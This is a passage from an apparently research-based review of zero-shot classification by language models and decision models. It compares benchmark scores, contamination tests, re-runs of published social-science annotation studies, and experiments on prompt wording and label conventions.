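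The paper advises that checking a small sample by hand is useful but "not necessary in many cases". Its own results are a good argument against skipping the check, because GPT-5's accuracy was below 71.4% on a quarter of the tasks, and a user who doesn't check can't know whether their task is one of them. By May 2026 the tone had changed a little. In slides for a conference at Stanford, Asirvatham and colleagues wrote that validation "remains necessary" and described the failures on the lowest-scoring tasks as visible but limited. They also reported that accuracy tends to be lower on tasks the model itself rates as harder. Asking for this rating costs almost nothing and is worth doing, but a correlation across hundreds of tasks doesn't mean that the rating will identify a particular task on which the model does badly.

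### Jev on 37 datasets

In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the decision model Jev on 37 public datasets. They wrote one instruction per dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged, so another wording might have changed any single score. The main test took 346,009 requests and cost $9.15. For comparison, they gave the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the options' probabilities directly.

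| Dataset | Task | Measure | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | Accuracy | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | Accuracy | 96.4% | 95.4% |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation of a passage | Accuracy | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| CLINC150 | Requests to an assistant, 151 options | Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% |
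| Banking77 | Messages to a bank, 77 options | Accuracy | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Tone of financial news | Accuracy | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| Emotion | Short social-media posts, six emotions | Accuracy | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| AGB-DE | German contract clauses, void or valid | F1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Of the four scores above 95%, two are for film reviews and two are for tasks that don't involve sorting a user's texts. In total, 11 of the 37 datasets test reading comprehension, knowledge or common sense.

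Jev scored 38 points lower on Emotion than on IMDB, although both tasks involve naming the feeling in a short opinionated text. The cause is probably Emotion's labels, which come from hashtags. If someone writes about missing a train and adds a hashtag for joy, a classifier that chooses sadness is marked wrong. Gemma, which is far weaker than Jev on most of the harder tasks, scored 56.9% on Emotion, less than two points behind Jev. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the gap was 30 points. When a weak model and a strong one get similar scores, the labels or the definitions are a more plausible explanation than the models' abilities, though the models could also share a weakness.

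The German contract clauses come from consumer terms and conditions, and the task is to decide whether each one is void under German law. Only 4.9% are void. Labeling every clause void would give an F1 of 0.09, so Jev's 0.20 is a modest improvement. Qwen never flagged a clause, so its F1 is zero even though its accuracy is about 95%. This task requires legal knowledge that is not in the text, and many valuable deployment tasks also require outside knowledge.

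Scores also varied widely when the question stayed the same. In LLM-AggreFact, the model must judge whether a document supports a claim, and the texts come from eleven sources. Jev's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims) ranged from 59.8% on one source to 90.6% on another. Belebele contains the same reading-comprehension questions in 122 language varieties, and guessing gets 25% right. Jev got 97.2% right in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. This is close to a pure case of covariate shift, since the right answers are the same in every language.

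Some poor scores came from the choice of threshold. UNFAIR-ToS consists of clauses from online terms of service, and the task is to identify which of eight kinds of unfair term, if any, each clause contains. Jev's F1, pooled over the eight kinds, was 0.50 at the default threshold of 0.5. Deußer and colleagues then used 1,000 labelled training examples to choose a threshold for each kind, and F1 rose to 0.75 with the same probabilities. Jev had ranked the clauses almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.994, but its probabilities were too high. Across the datasets with many rare labels, its average probability of "yes" was 21%, while only 4% of the true answers were "yes". The same tuning did not improve the results on the German clauses, because Jev could not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough for any threshold to help.

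This also makes a zero-shot score hard to interpret. An F1 of 0.50 may come from a very good classifier with a bad threshold, or it may be the best the model can do, and finding out which requires labeled examples.

Jev's confidence is a poor guide to how accurate it is on a given task. Within a dataset, confidence is useful for picking out the answers most likely to be right. On Banking77, the more confident half of the answers were 96.3% right. But calibration was worst on the datasets where accuracy was lowest. The expected calibration error was 0.28 on Emotion, compared with 0.02 on IMDB. A company that sees high average confidence on its own tickets therefore can't conclude that most of the answers are right.

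### BTZSC and its 22 datasets

Aarab presented the third study, BTZSC, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Aarab chose its 22 datasets from an existing collection to cover four kinds of task, several subject areas, and texts from under 20 to over 250 tokens long. Each label becomes a full sentence, such as a statement that the overall sentiment of an Amazon review is positive.

The best of the 38 models, a reranker called Qwen3-Reranker-8B, had an average macro-F1 of 0.72. The best language model, Mistral-Nemo, reached 0.67. These averages are a poor guide to performance on any one task. Mistral-Nemo averaged 0.84 on sentiment, 0.69 on topics, 0.46 on intent and 0.36 on emotion, and the standard deviation across all 22 datasets was 0.25. With those figures, the formula for a new task gives an interval from 0.14 to more than 1, which is so wide that it provides almost no information.

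Part of that spread arises because macro-F1 tends to fall as the number of categories rises. Scores are likely to be above average for two clearly different categories and below average for 60 overlapping ones. But scores also vary widely within a single kind of task. On topic classification alone, Mistral-Nemo's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24.

Aarab tested no language model with more than 12 billion parameters, so current large models would score higher. The variation between tasks is more likely to persist than the scores themselves, since it also appears in the results for GPT-5 and Jev.

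BTZSC offers some support for choosing models by rank. The models ranked in a similar order on eight classification tasks from a different benchmark, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.69. Ignoring ties, that means about 85% of pairs of models kept the same order. However, the 38 models range from nearly useless to good, and pairs that differ so much in quality are easy to order.

Many of the 22 datasets are similar. Four contain the same sort of Wikipedia comment, labelled for toxicity, insults, obscenity and threats, and three more come from a single collection on social bias. Five of the six sentiment datasets are reviews labelled positive or negative. Six of the 22, including IMDB, Banking77 and Emotion, are also among the 37 datasets on which Deußer and colleagues tested Jev.

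### Contamination

All three studies used public datasets, so some of the scores may partly measure memory. Researchers have tried several ways of detecting this.

The most common test for contamination compares accuracy on datasets from before and after a model's training cut-off. GPT-5's average accuracy was 81.4% on 716 tasks from datasets posted before its cut-off in September 2024, and 80.6% on 425 tasks from datasets posted afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 2.5. Asirvatham and colleagues found no significant change for any of the eight models they could test this way. Taken at face value, the GPT-5 result rules out contamination as the main source of the model's accuracy, though contamination could still account for a few points.

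The test's main weakness is its dates, which record when a dataset first appeared on Hugging Face. The labels may have been on a university's website for years before that. Asirvatham and colleagues looked at some examples and found little sign of this. But by their dates, none of the 1,141 tasks existed before September 2021, the cut-off of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That seems unlikely for a collection drawn largely from academic work, and suggests that some of the "new" datasets are copies of old ones. If so, the two groups are more alike than they should be, and the test would miss some contamination. The confidence interval should probably also be wider, because several tasks come from the same dataset.

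A smaller test in the same paper used Metacritic film reviews, which have better dates because each review carries its own. GPT-5 predicted each user's score from the review's text, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores did not fall for reviews written after the cut-off.

Even with correct dates, newer datasets can be harder or easier than older ones. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) added a control for this. It used tables rather than plain text, with 24 well-known datasets and 8 published after October 2024. GPT-4o-mini's average AUC was 0.73 on the old datasets and 0.66 on the new ones. The new ones were probably harder, because TabPFN-3 Plus, a model built for tables that learns from 16 labelled rows, also did worse on them. The size of its fall is unclear, since one of the paper's tables gives about 0.04 and the text gives about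 0.08. If the smaller figure is right, difficulty may explain only part of GPT-4o-mini's fall, and contamination could explain the rest.

Another approach is to compare small models with large ones, because a small model has less room to memorise datasets. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, had a higher median accuracy than the much larger but older GPT-4o. That is hard to explain if the scores depend on recalling individual labels. It is weaker evidence against a subtler kind of contamination, where a model has learned a dataset's annotation conventions. A rule such as "complaints about late cards go under delivery" takes little room to store, and a small model could learn it by training on a large one's answers.

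Researchers can also test directly for memorised items. Deußer and colleagues did this after Jev scored higher in calculation-heavy subjects (94.3%) than in other subjects (91.3%) on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The result was strange because TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses and Jev does not write out intermediate steps. Both open models scored lower in the calculation-heavy subjects than in the others, and so did Jev on a similar exam in Chinese.

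They tried two changes to the questions:

- Moving every answer to a different letter left Jev's accuracy at 94.3%, so it had not memorised the letters.
- Hiding the question and showing only the answers cut its accuracy to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It was therefore not recognising the right answer from the list of options alone.

Neither change can show whether Jev memorised questions together with their answers. Replacing the numbers in the questions would, but nobody has reported that test yet. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure in training the most plausible explanation and advise caution about Jev's results on other long-established English benchmarks, which would include the film reviews on which it scores 96%.

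Probes can also raise false alarms. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research* listed a December 2025 paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, but a reader noticed that the model was released two months before the paper appeared. Grushina and colleagues asked models to recognise each of their 24 older datasets and fill in missing cells, and flagged only two datasets as probably leaked.

On this evidence, contamination probably adds little to the average score across hundreds of obscure datasets. It could add a lot to the score on a famous benchmark when the model's training data is secret, and outsiders currently can't rule that out. These tests also compare only old public datasets with new public ones, so they can't show whether public datasets are a good stand-in for a company's own texts.

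### A new test that needs expert judgement

A task created after a model was trained avoids most of these doubts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built one from 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. They estimate that human experts would get 77% right. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, got 60%.

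Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about in both cases. That researcher's preference is the gold label, and the 77% comes from comparing it with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

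A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not.

Two of the models' mistakes are relevant to ordinary classification. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but they could test this on only 18 pairs.

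A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is correct, since the researchers covered 15 proposals in 90 minutes of reading and an hour of discussion. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but higher settings did not consistently help the other models.

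TASTE is consistent with the median of 85% across public datasets, because it is a single task that its builders chose for its difficulty. But it does show that models among the best at most things can still be close to useless on a judgement on which experts moderately agree, and a user could not have foreseen this from the models' other scores.

It also shows that getting usable gold labels can take a lot of work. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A company whose staff agree that rarely about its categories can't learn much from an accuracy score, because a classifier that matches one employee's labels will often contradict another's.

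## Re-runs of published studies with newer models

In a re-run, researchers keep a published study's texts, human labels and measure of success, but replace the people or trained model that did the classifying with a zero-shot classifier. For example, research assistants labelled US congressional speeches by their tone towards immigration. In a re-run, GPT-4 gets the same speeches and instructions, and researchers count how often it agrees with the assistants.

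Re-runs have two advantages over tests on public datasets. The original researchers needed the labels to answer a question, so the tasks are closer to deployment tasks than most benchmarks are. The original study also provides a baseline. A score of 70% is easier to judge if a model trained for the task got 90% on the same texts. But re-runs cover only studies that people finished and published, so they leave out tasks on which the labellers never agreed.

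### From four datasets to 27 tasks

The best-known early case for zero-shot classifiers is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, March 2023). ChatGPT labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles from four samples for relevance, stance, topic and framing. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers from MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

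ChatGPT's repeated answers also agreed with each other more often than trained annotators did. This is weak evidence of quality, because a classifier's answers agree perfectly if it makes the same mistake every time. Four samples are also very few to generalise from. In the earlier prediction-interval example, 20 benchmarks left the accuracy on a new task uncertain by 26 points either way, and four would leave it far more uncertain.

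Two months later, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 language models on 25 English benchmarks and reached a more cautious conclusion. On classification, the zero-shot models agreed fairly well with people but did not outperform the best fine-tuned models, which had been trained on labelled examples of each task. Ziems and colleagues recommended adding language models to human labelling teams.

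Their benchmarks were established ones, so the labels might have been in the models' training data. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, avoided this problem by taking 27 yes-or-no tasks from 11 recent articles in leading journals and using only labels that were in password-protected archives or that they had requested from the researchers. The tasks include deciding whether a tweet criticises a scientific paper, whether a Syrian death record describes a targeted killing, and whether a sentence in a party manifesto is about the future.

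Pangakis and Wolken turned each study's codebook into an instruction and had GPT-4 label 250 texts. They read its errors, revised the instruction, sometimes adding misclassified texts as examples, and then scored GPT-4 on up to 1,000 other texts per task. This is not strictly zero-shot. The revisions helped only modestly, though, so somebody who writes an instruction and stops there should expect slightly worse results than these:

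| | Lowest task | Median | Mean | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Precision | 3% | 65% | 62% | 96% |
| Recall | 25% | 83% | 75% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's median accuracy was 85%, the same figure that GPT-5 reached on more than a thousand public tasks. On a task with the median prevalence, 24.5%, a program that never flags anything would be about 75% accurate, so precision and recall are more informative here. On nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the true cases (recall below 50%) or most of its flags were wrong (precision below 50%). On three of those tasks, both were below 50%. Both exceeded 70% on only eight tasks.

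Scores also varied within a single study. On two questions about the same congressional speeches, GPT-4's F1 was 0.26 and 0.81.

Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, so GPT-4 usually flagged too many texts rather than too few. Flagging too many is easier to handle when staff check the flagged texts, because they can remove the false alarms.

Unpublished labels matter because a model can't have memorised them. GPT-4 may well have seen the tweets and speeches in training, but almost certainly not the research assistants' labels. Pangakis and Wolken suggest that this may explain why GPT-4 did worse here than in earlier studies. That is plausible, but they had no matching set of tasks with public labels for comparison, and their tasks may simply have been harder. Their results are stronger evidence that scores still vary widely between tasks when contamination is very unlikely.

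It is also hard to predict which tasks will go badly. Text length and reading difficulty were unrelated to GPT-4's F1. GPT-4 did poorly where the original labellers had often disagreed, but high agreement did not guarantee a good score. After seeing the results, Pangakis and Wolken noted that it had done better on tasks that resembled summarising, and worse on tasks where the answer depended on cultural knowledge or on the rest of a conversation.

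The comparison model was BERT, a much smaller and older model trained on the human labels. With 250 training texts, BERT scored lower than GPT-4 on 18 of the 27 tasks. With 1,000, it scored higher on 10 of the 14 tasks that had enough labels. GPT-4's scores on those 10 tasks were therefore well below what a model could achieve on the same labels.

### The social science suite three years later

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4. In September 2026, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki) repeated 18 of the classification tasks of Ziems and colleagues with Jev and 19 language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used the same 7,977 test items, gold labels and instructions. Ibrahim and Zaki registered their hypotheses in advance and set three tasks aside as a pilot, so their main results for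 Jev cover 15 tasks.

The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for eight of the tasks. RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019, which Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each task.

| Task | RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) | Best language model (2026) | Jev (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of figurative language | 99.2 | 17.5 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Ideology of news articles | 85.1 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 65.4 |
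| Misinformation | 81.6 | 26.9 | 83.9 | 79.6 |
| Politeness | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 57.3 |
| Emotion | 71.6 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 48.4 |
| Empathy | 71.6 | 6.4 | 31.4 | 26.9 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 33.3 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 56.1 |
| Features of Indian English | 3.0 | 23.2 | 59.8 | 64.0 |

The best 2026 model beat the GPT-4 of 2023 on 16 of the 18 tasks. Part of this improvement probably comes from answers that are easier for the scoring program to process. GPT-4 scored below random guessing on seven tasks, which is hard to explain unless it often refused to answer or replied in a form the program couldn't read.

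Even so, the best zero-shot model trails RoBERTa on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published RoBERTa score. That count is approximate, because four of the nine gaps are smaller than 3 points, which is within the noise for test sets of about 500 items. But three of the language models' eight wins are against a RoBERTa that had learned almost nothing. Its score of 33.3 for persuasion is what a program gets by giving the same answer every time to a balanced yes-or-no question. The comparison also uses the best zero-shot model for each task, while a user has to pick one before seeing any results.

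Jev's median accuracy on the 15 main tasks was 61%. It trailed the best language model on 14 of them, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1, though that model cost a median of 44 times as much. The test sets contain roughly equal numbers of each category, so a user whose category is rare should expect lower precision than on these test sets.

Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether five task features predicted how close Jev came to the best language model: the number of options, label balance, text length, text type (a single statement, a conversation or a document), and RoBERTa's score. None did. With only 15 tasks, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and three of the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.44, so some of these features may matter a little, but none is a usable guide for a new task.

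The researchers predicted that Jev's confidence would be unusually unreliable on Indian English, because it is probably rare in the training data. Instead, Indian English was one of Jev's best-calibrated tasks, and the only one of the 15 on which Jev outscored all 19 language models.

### Confident and wrong about empathy

The worst case was the empathy task, in which the model has to decide whether a reply in an online peer-support conversation explores the other person's experience strongly, weakly or not at all. Jev gave 78% of the replies a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those answers were right. Guessing gets 33%, because the three categories are equally common. Jev put 85% of all replies under "not at all".

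Other models made the same mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash put most of the replies under "not at all", and eleven small open decision models all had a macro-F1 below 36. Claude Opus 5 had the best-calibrated confidence across the suite, with a median calibration error of 0.07, but its error on this task was 0.51. Checking one model's answers against another's would therefore have given false reassurance, because the two would mostly have agreed.

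RoBERTa scored 71.6 on the same task, which suggests that the labels follow a pattern a model can learn from examples. The zero-shot models had only the definitions, and the labellers evidently classified many replies as exploration that the models did not.

High confidence was a better sign that an answer was right on other tasks. On the median task, 38% of Jev's answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, and about 82% of those were right. Even leaving out empathy, that accuracy ranged from 61% for predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic to 98% for figurative language.

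### A better model also makes new mistakes

Ziems and colleagues published ChatGPT's individual answers from 2023, so Ibrahim and Zaki could compare them with Jev's, text by text, on 14 tasks. Accuracy rose from 49% with ChatGPT to 59% with Jev. Jev correctly labelled 1,434 texts that ChatGPT had got wrong, but mislabelled 811 that ChatGPT had got right. Switching to a more accurate classifier can therefore still introduce hundreds of new errors, on kinds of text where a team's staff have learned to trust the labels.

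All of these tasks were public before the 2026 models existed, so contamination is possible. On Emotion, two small decision models, decider-2b (2 billion parameters) and Von (0.4 billion), scored 81.0 and 76.6, beating RoBERTa and all 19 large language models. On Indian English, they scored only 31.3 and 8.6. The most likely explanation is that their training data included Emotion's labels. Those labels come from hashtags, and the definitions of the six emotions don't show which posts tend to carry which hashtag.

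### Jev in 24 papers

The largest re-run so far is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026). Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from four language-technology conferences and chose 24 that contained a classifier, rater or ranker. In each paper, they replaced that component with Jev but kept the original test data and measure. They quoted the paper's label definitions word for word in the instructions, which they finalized before running Jev on any test items. This gave 46 test sets with published scores for comparison.

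They counted a match when Jev scored higher than the paper's method or at most 0.5 points lower.

| Test sets | Number | Jev matched or beat the paper's method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 12 |
| Paper's method not trained on the paper's labels | 8 | 8 |
| Paper's method trained on the paper's labels | 38 | 4 |
| Two possible labels | 6 | 5 |
| More than 300 possible labels | 5 | 0 |

Jev won every comparison with methods that had never trained on the paper's labels (second row), but almost none with methods that had (third row). Two of its four wins in the third row were over methods that had been given only a few examples per category.

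Jev's successes were mostly simple judgements with self-explanatory labels, such as whether a statement is true, whether a chatbot refused a request, or which of 53 subject areas a scientific abstract belongs to (79.0% accuracy, against 70.2% for the paper's method). On other tasks it was far behind. Its macro-F1 for spotting harmful advice in Reddit replies was 78.4, against 96.5 for the paper's method. When it scored students' essays, its agreement with the instructors was 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.69 for the paper's method.

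Jev had particular trouble with long lists of labels. It reached a median of 87% of the paper's score on tasks with at most ten possible answers, but 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. One task was to match a passage from a security report to one of 737 known attack techniques. Jev's first choice was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% for a trained model. The trained model had seen examples of how analysts describe the techniques, while Jev had only the techniques' names and descriptions.

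Jev did about as well as the papers' own prompted language models, or better, on 22 of the 30 test sets that had such a result. Jev would therefore often have been a good choice over an older chat model, but replacing a trained classifier with it would usually have reduced accuracy.

Decision models from other companies had similar results. Šuppa and Kopčan sorted the test sets into three groups by whether the decision model matched the paper's method, only the paper's prompted language model, or neither. They ran all the models on 45 test sets. For Clef, OpenAI's Decisions API and Microsoft-Decision-1, at least 37 of the 45 fell into the same group as they did for Jev.

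### Annotation conventions

Jev scored below the paper's method on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each. The cause was an unstated annotation convention for 18 test sets, a large set of labels for 4, and overly coarse probabilities for 1. The other 11 had different or unclear causes.

The main example is a set of 900 hateful posts, which the classifier has to sort into six kinds. Jev gave the label "Incitement to Violence" to 85 posts. The label's plain meaning is that a post encourages people to commit violence, but the labellers also used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, so 150 posts carry it in the gold labels. Even if all 85 of Jev's choices were right, its recall would be only 57%.

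Ibrahim and Zaki's suite includes posts from the same source, and Jev had the same trouble with them. It chose "incitement" for only 23 of the 83 posts that the labellers had called incitement, and for 35 of the 83 that they had called threatening. Many of those 35 answers may be reasonable by the ordinary meanings of "incitement" and "threatening".

The evidence that conventions are the main cause comes from a list of causes that a language model drafted and one of the researchers checked, changing the main cause on 7 of the 34 test sets. The list marks only 5 of the 18 convention cases as high-confidence. One of those five, a task to decide which of two events in a news story came first, doesn't fit this explanation well. The instruction already quoted the labellers' rule, which was to choose a specific order if 80% confident of it and otherwise "vague", but Jev still scored 14 points below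 the paper's method.

The other decision models provide some support. Clef, OpenAI's model and Microsoft-Decision-1 all scored below the paper's method on every convention test set they ran on, as one would expect if the instructions lacked something the labellers knew. However, Clef and Microsoft-Decision-1 are both built on Qwen models, so the three results are not fully independent.

Šuppa and Kopčan also tested directly whether missing conventions cause errors. They had already used a language model and labelled examples to improve the instructions (the next part describes how), and 65 sentences in the improved versions stated a convention. They added these sentences to the original instructions and changed nothing else. The average score rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4). On a task about whether tweets support or oppose something, two of the three sets of sentences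 raised the score by more than 9 points, but on several other tasks the added sentences made almost no difference.

Deleting the same sentences from the improved instructions lowered scores by 1.3 points. The drop was not statistically significant, and it was not clearly different from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text.

Writing down conventions helps, but it adds little compared with the 14.4 points gained from the complete improved questions. The 65 sentences may describe the labellers' practice poorly, since a language model inferred them from Jev's errors and a labelling team's habits may be hard to put into a sentence. Or some of the 18 shortfalls may have causes other than conventions. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Users sorting their own texts have an advantage because they can ask the colleagues who made the rules.

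### What 500 labelled examples recover

Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much labelled examples could reduce the shortfall. They used 13 scoring tasks on which Jev was behind. They had picked eight of these for their large gaps, which they attributed to conventions. Each method had 500 training labels and a separate validation set for choosing between versions.

The re-runs report the share of the gap that each method closed. On the task about tweets, for example, Jev scored 60.7 from the instruction alone and 77.0 with improved questions, while the paper's method scored 81.2. The improved questions therefore closed 16.3 points, or 80%, of the 20.5-point gap between the instruction alone and the paper's method.

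| Method | How it uses the labels | Median share of gap closed | Tasks where it matched the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Corrects Jev's probabilities, mainly for how common each category is | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Trains a small model such as RoBERTa | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Optimised questions | Searches for better questions to ask Jev | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights in the open model Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 |

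The search for better questions works in rounds. In each round, a language model is given the best questions so far and some of the worst errors, and proposes 20 variants. Jev answers them all on 400 labelled texts. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) then learns to predict the gold label from Jev's answers, and the questions that give the best predictions go on to the next round. A question can therefore be useful even if Jev's own choice is often wrong, as long as Jev's answers differ between the categories. A search cost a median of $1.66 and took 11 minutes, while LoRA took about an hour on a high-end graphics processor.

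On the hateful posts, the optimised questions raised Jev's macro-F1 from 41.9 to 61.2, slightly above the paper's 60.0. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, they raised accuracy only from 77.0% to 81.8%, compared with 92.4% for the paper's method.

These figures are less certain than the medians suggest. Counting the validation set, the search needed between 876 and 1,500 labels, rather than 500. The 95% interval for the 72% median runs from 41% to 97%. Šuppa and Kopčan also developed the search on eight of the 13 tasks, including their test data, which could have inflated its results. The other five tasks are a fairer test because they were selected by a fixed rule after the search was final. Their median was also 72%, with a range from 33% to 106%.

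The LoRA result is the most informative about why zero-shot classifiers fall short. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B was about as good at these tasks as the decision models. After training on 500 examples, it came close to methods that had used the papers' full training sets. The model therefore mainly lacked information about how these particular labellers had used their labels, since a lack of ability can hardly explain most of the original gap.

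### The same model on popular benchmarks

Jev's median accuracy on the social science tasks in these re-runs was 61%, far below its best-known scores, such as the 96.5% on film reviews reported in the previous section. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, so a comparison on the same texts is more useful. Two of the popular benchmarks, CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) and Banking77 (messages to a bank), allow such a comparison. Jev's accuracy on their standard versions was 89.5% and 79.7%, respectively.

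One of the 24 papers makes these benchmarks more like real use. It hides half of the intents (the things a user might want), and the classifier has to detect when a request fits none of those that remain. Jev's macro-F1 on this version was 86.0 for CLINC150 and 71.2 for Banking77, which is 10 to 12 points below the paper's trained method (95.7 and 83.2). The original benchmarks use a different measure, so it is unclear how much harder this version is for Jev.

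Another paper uses CLINC150 for an assistant that asks the customer a question when it is unsure. For each request, a statistical procedure lists plausible intents, and the list should include the right one 99% of the time. If the list has only one intent, the assistant acts on it. The list had only one intent for 97% of requests with the paper's method and 0% with Jev, although Jev's top answer was right 92.6% of the time.

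Because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, it gave the right intent a probability of exactly zero on 1.8% of the items used to set up the procedure. (The earlier observation that Jev never returns zeros evidently does not hold for questions with this many options.) The procedure tolerates only 1%, so it had to put all 150 intents on every list. With Microsoft-Decision-1, which does not round to two decimals, the list had a single intent for 85% of requests. A user could not have predicted this problem from accuracy on CLINC150 alone.

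### Limits of the re-runs

The 12 matches out of 46 can't be used to estimate how often Jev can replace a trained classifier, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked the 24 papers by hand and chose 15 of them as likely hard cases. A random selection would probably have produced a higher share of matches. They also report that they could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were self-explanatory, so users will have difficulty telling whether their own task resembles the hard cases or the easy ones.

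All the texts in both 2026 re-runs are in English. Given how far Jev's reading comprehension fell in Nigerian Fulfulde, the results may be a poor guide to accuracy in languages with less training data.

Both re-runs also take the original gold labels as correct. The relabelling study by Nahum and colleagues suggests that wrong labels lower a model's score less when it was trained on labels from the same team, because it can learn the team's systematic mistakes along with its rules. Part of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods may therefore come from labelling errors that the trained models reproduce and Jev does not, and so may part of the 97% that LoRA recovered. To separate these errors from real differences in accuracy, people would have to relabel a sample of the disagreements without seeing either answer, and neither re-run did this.

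## Controlled experiments on prompts, labels and options

The re-runs don't show what caused many of the errors, because the texts, categories and instructions all differ between studies. In a controlled experiment, researchers give a model the same texts twice and change one thing in the request, such as its wording or the order of the options. If more labels change than when the model repeats the task with an identical request, the altered request caused the extra changes.

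Controlled experiments can show that a factor can matter, but not how often it does in practice, because the researchers choose both the texts and the size of the change. For example, *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by replacing one definition of a concept with a competing one. On average, this changed 40% to 47% of the models' labels for news texts about protests, a set that deliberately included borderline cases. It changed only 3% to 5% of their labels for randomly drawn texts checked for hate speech, since very few of those texts were hateful under any definition.

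### Wording of the instruction

Asirvatham and colleagues concluded that the wording of a prompt hardly matters. They had GPT rate 300 snippets from State of the Union speeches on ten attributes, such as patriotic rhetoric, from 0 to 100. They repeated this with 100 rewritten versions of the prompt, including one of 32 words and one of 563 words in mock-Shakespearean English. For each attribute, the average correlation with the ratings from the standard prompt was between 0.76 and 0.98, and short prompts did about as well as long ones.

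Even when two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.9, many texts can get different labels. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and a user counts the upper half of the texts as "patriotic". The two sets then disagree on about 14% of the texts, and with a correlation of 0.76 they disagree on about 23%. Correlation also doesn't measure shifts in the overall level. If a new prompt adds 15 points to every rating, the new ratings correlate perfectly with the original ones, but many texts can cross a fixed threshold.

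Mamaev and colleagues counted changed labels directly. Their figures are in the same range, although the two papers agree less on what to conclude. They paraphrased definitions without changing the rules, and had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label each text as "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". In 17 of 18 combinations of concept and model, a paraphrase changed between 1% and 15% of the labels on average. The exception was 22%, because Sonnet gave the same label to whole batches of texts. Some of Sonnet's other changes were also noise, since 8% of its labels changed in a small test that repeated the same prompts.

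Other studies report larger effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring the clauses of one prompt shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) used 20 prompts with the same meaning to sort questions by the type of answer they need, and agreement between pairs of prompts varied by more than 40 points.

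Averaging explains part of the difference. Asirvatham and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts, so a few bad ones would barely change their result, while the 28-point gap is between two phrasings of a single task.

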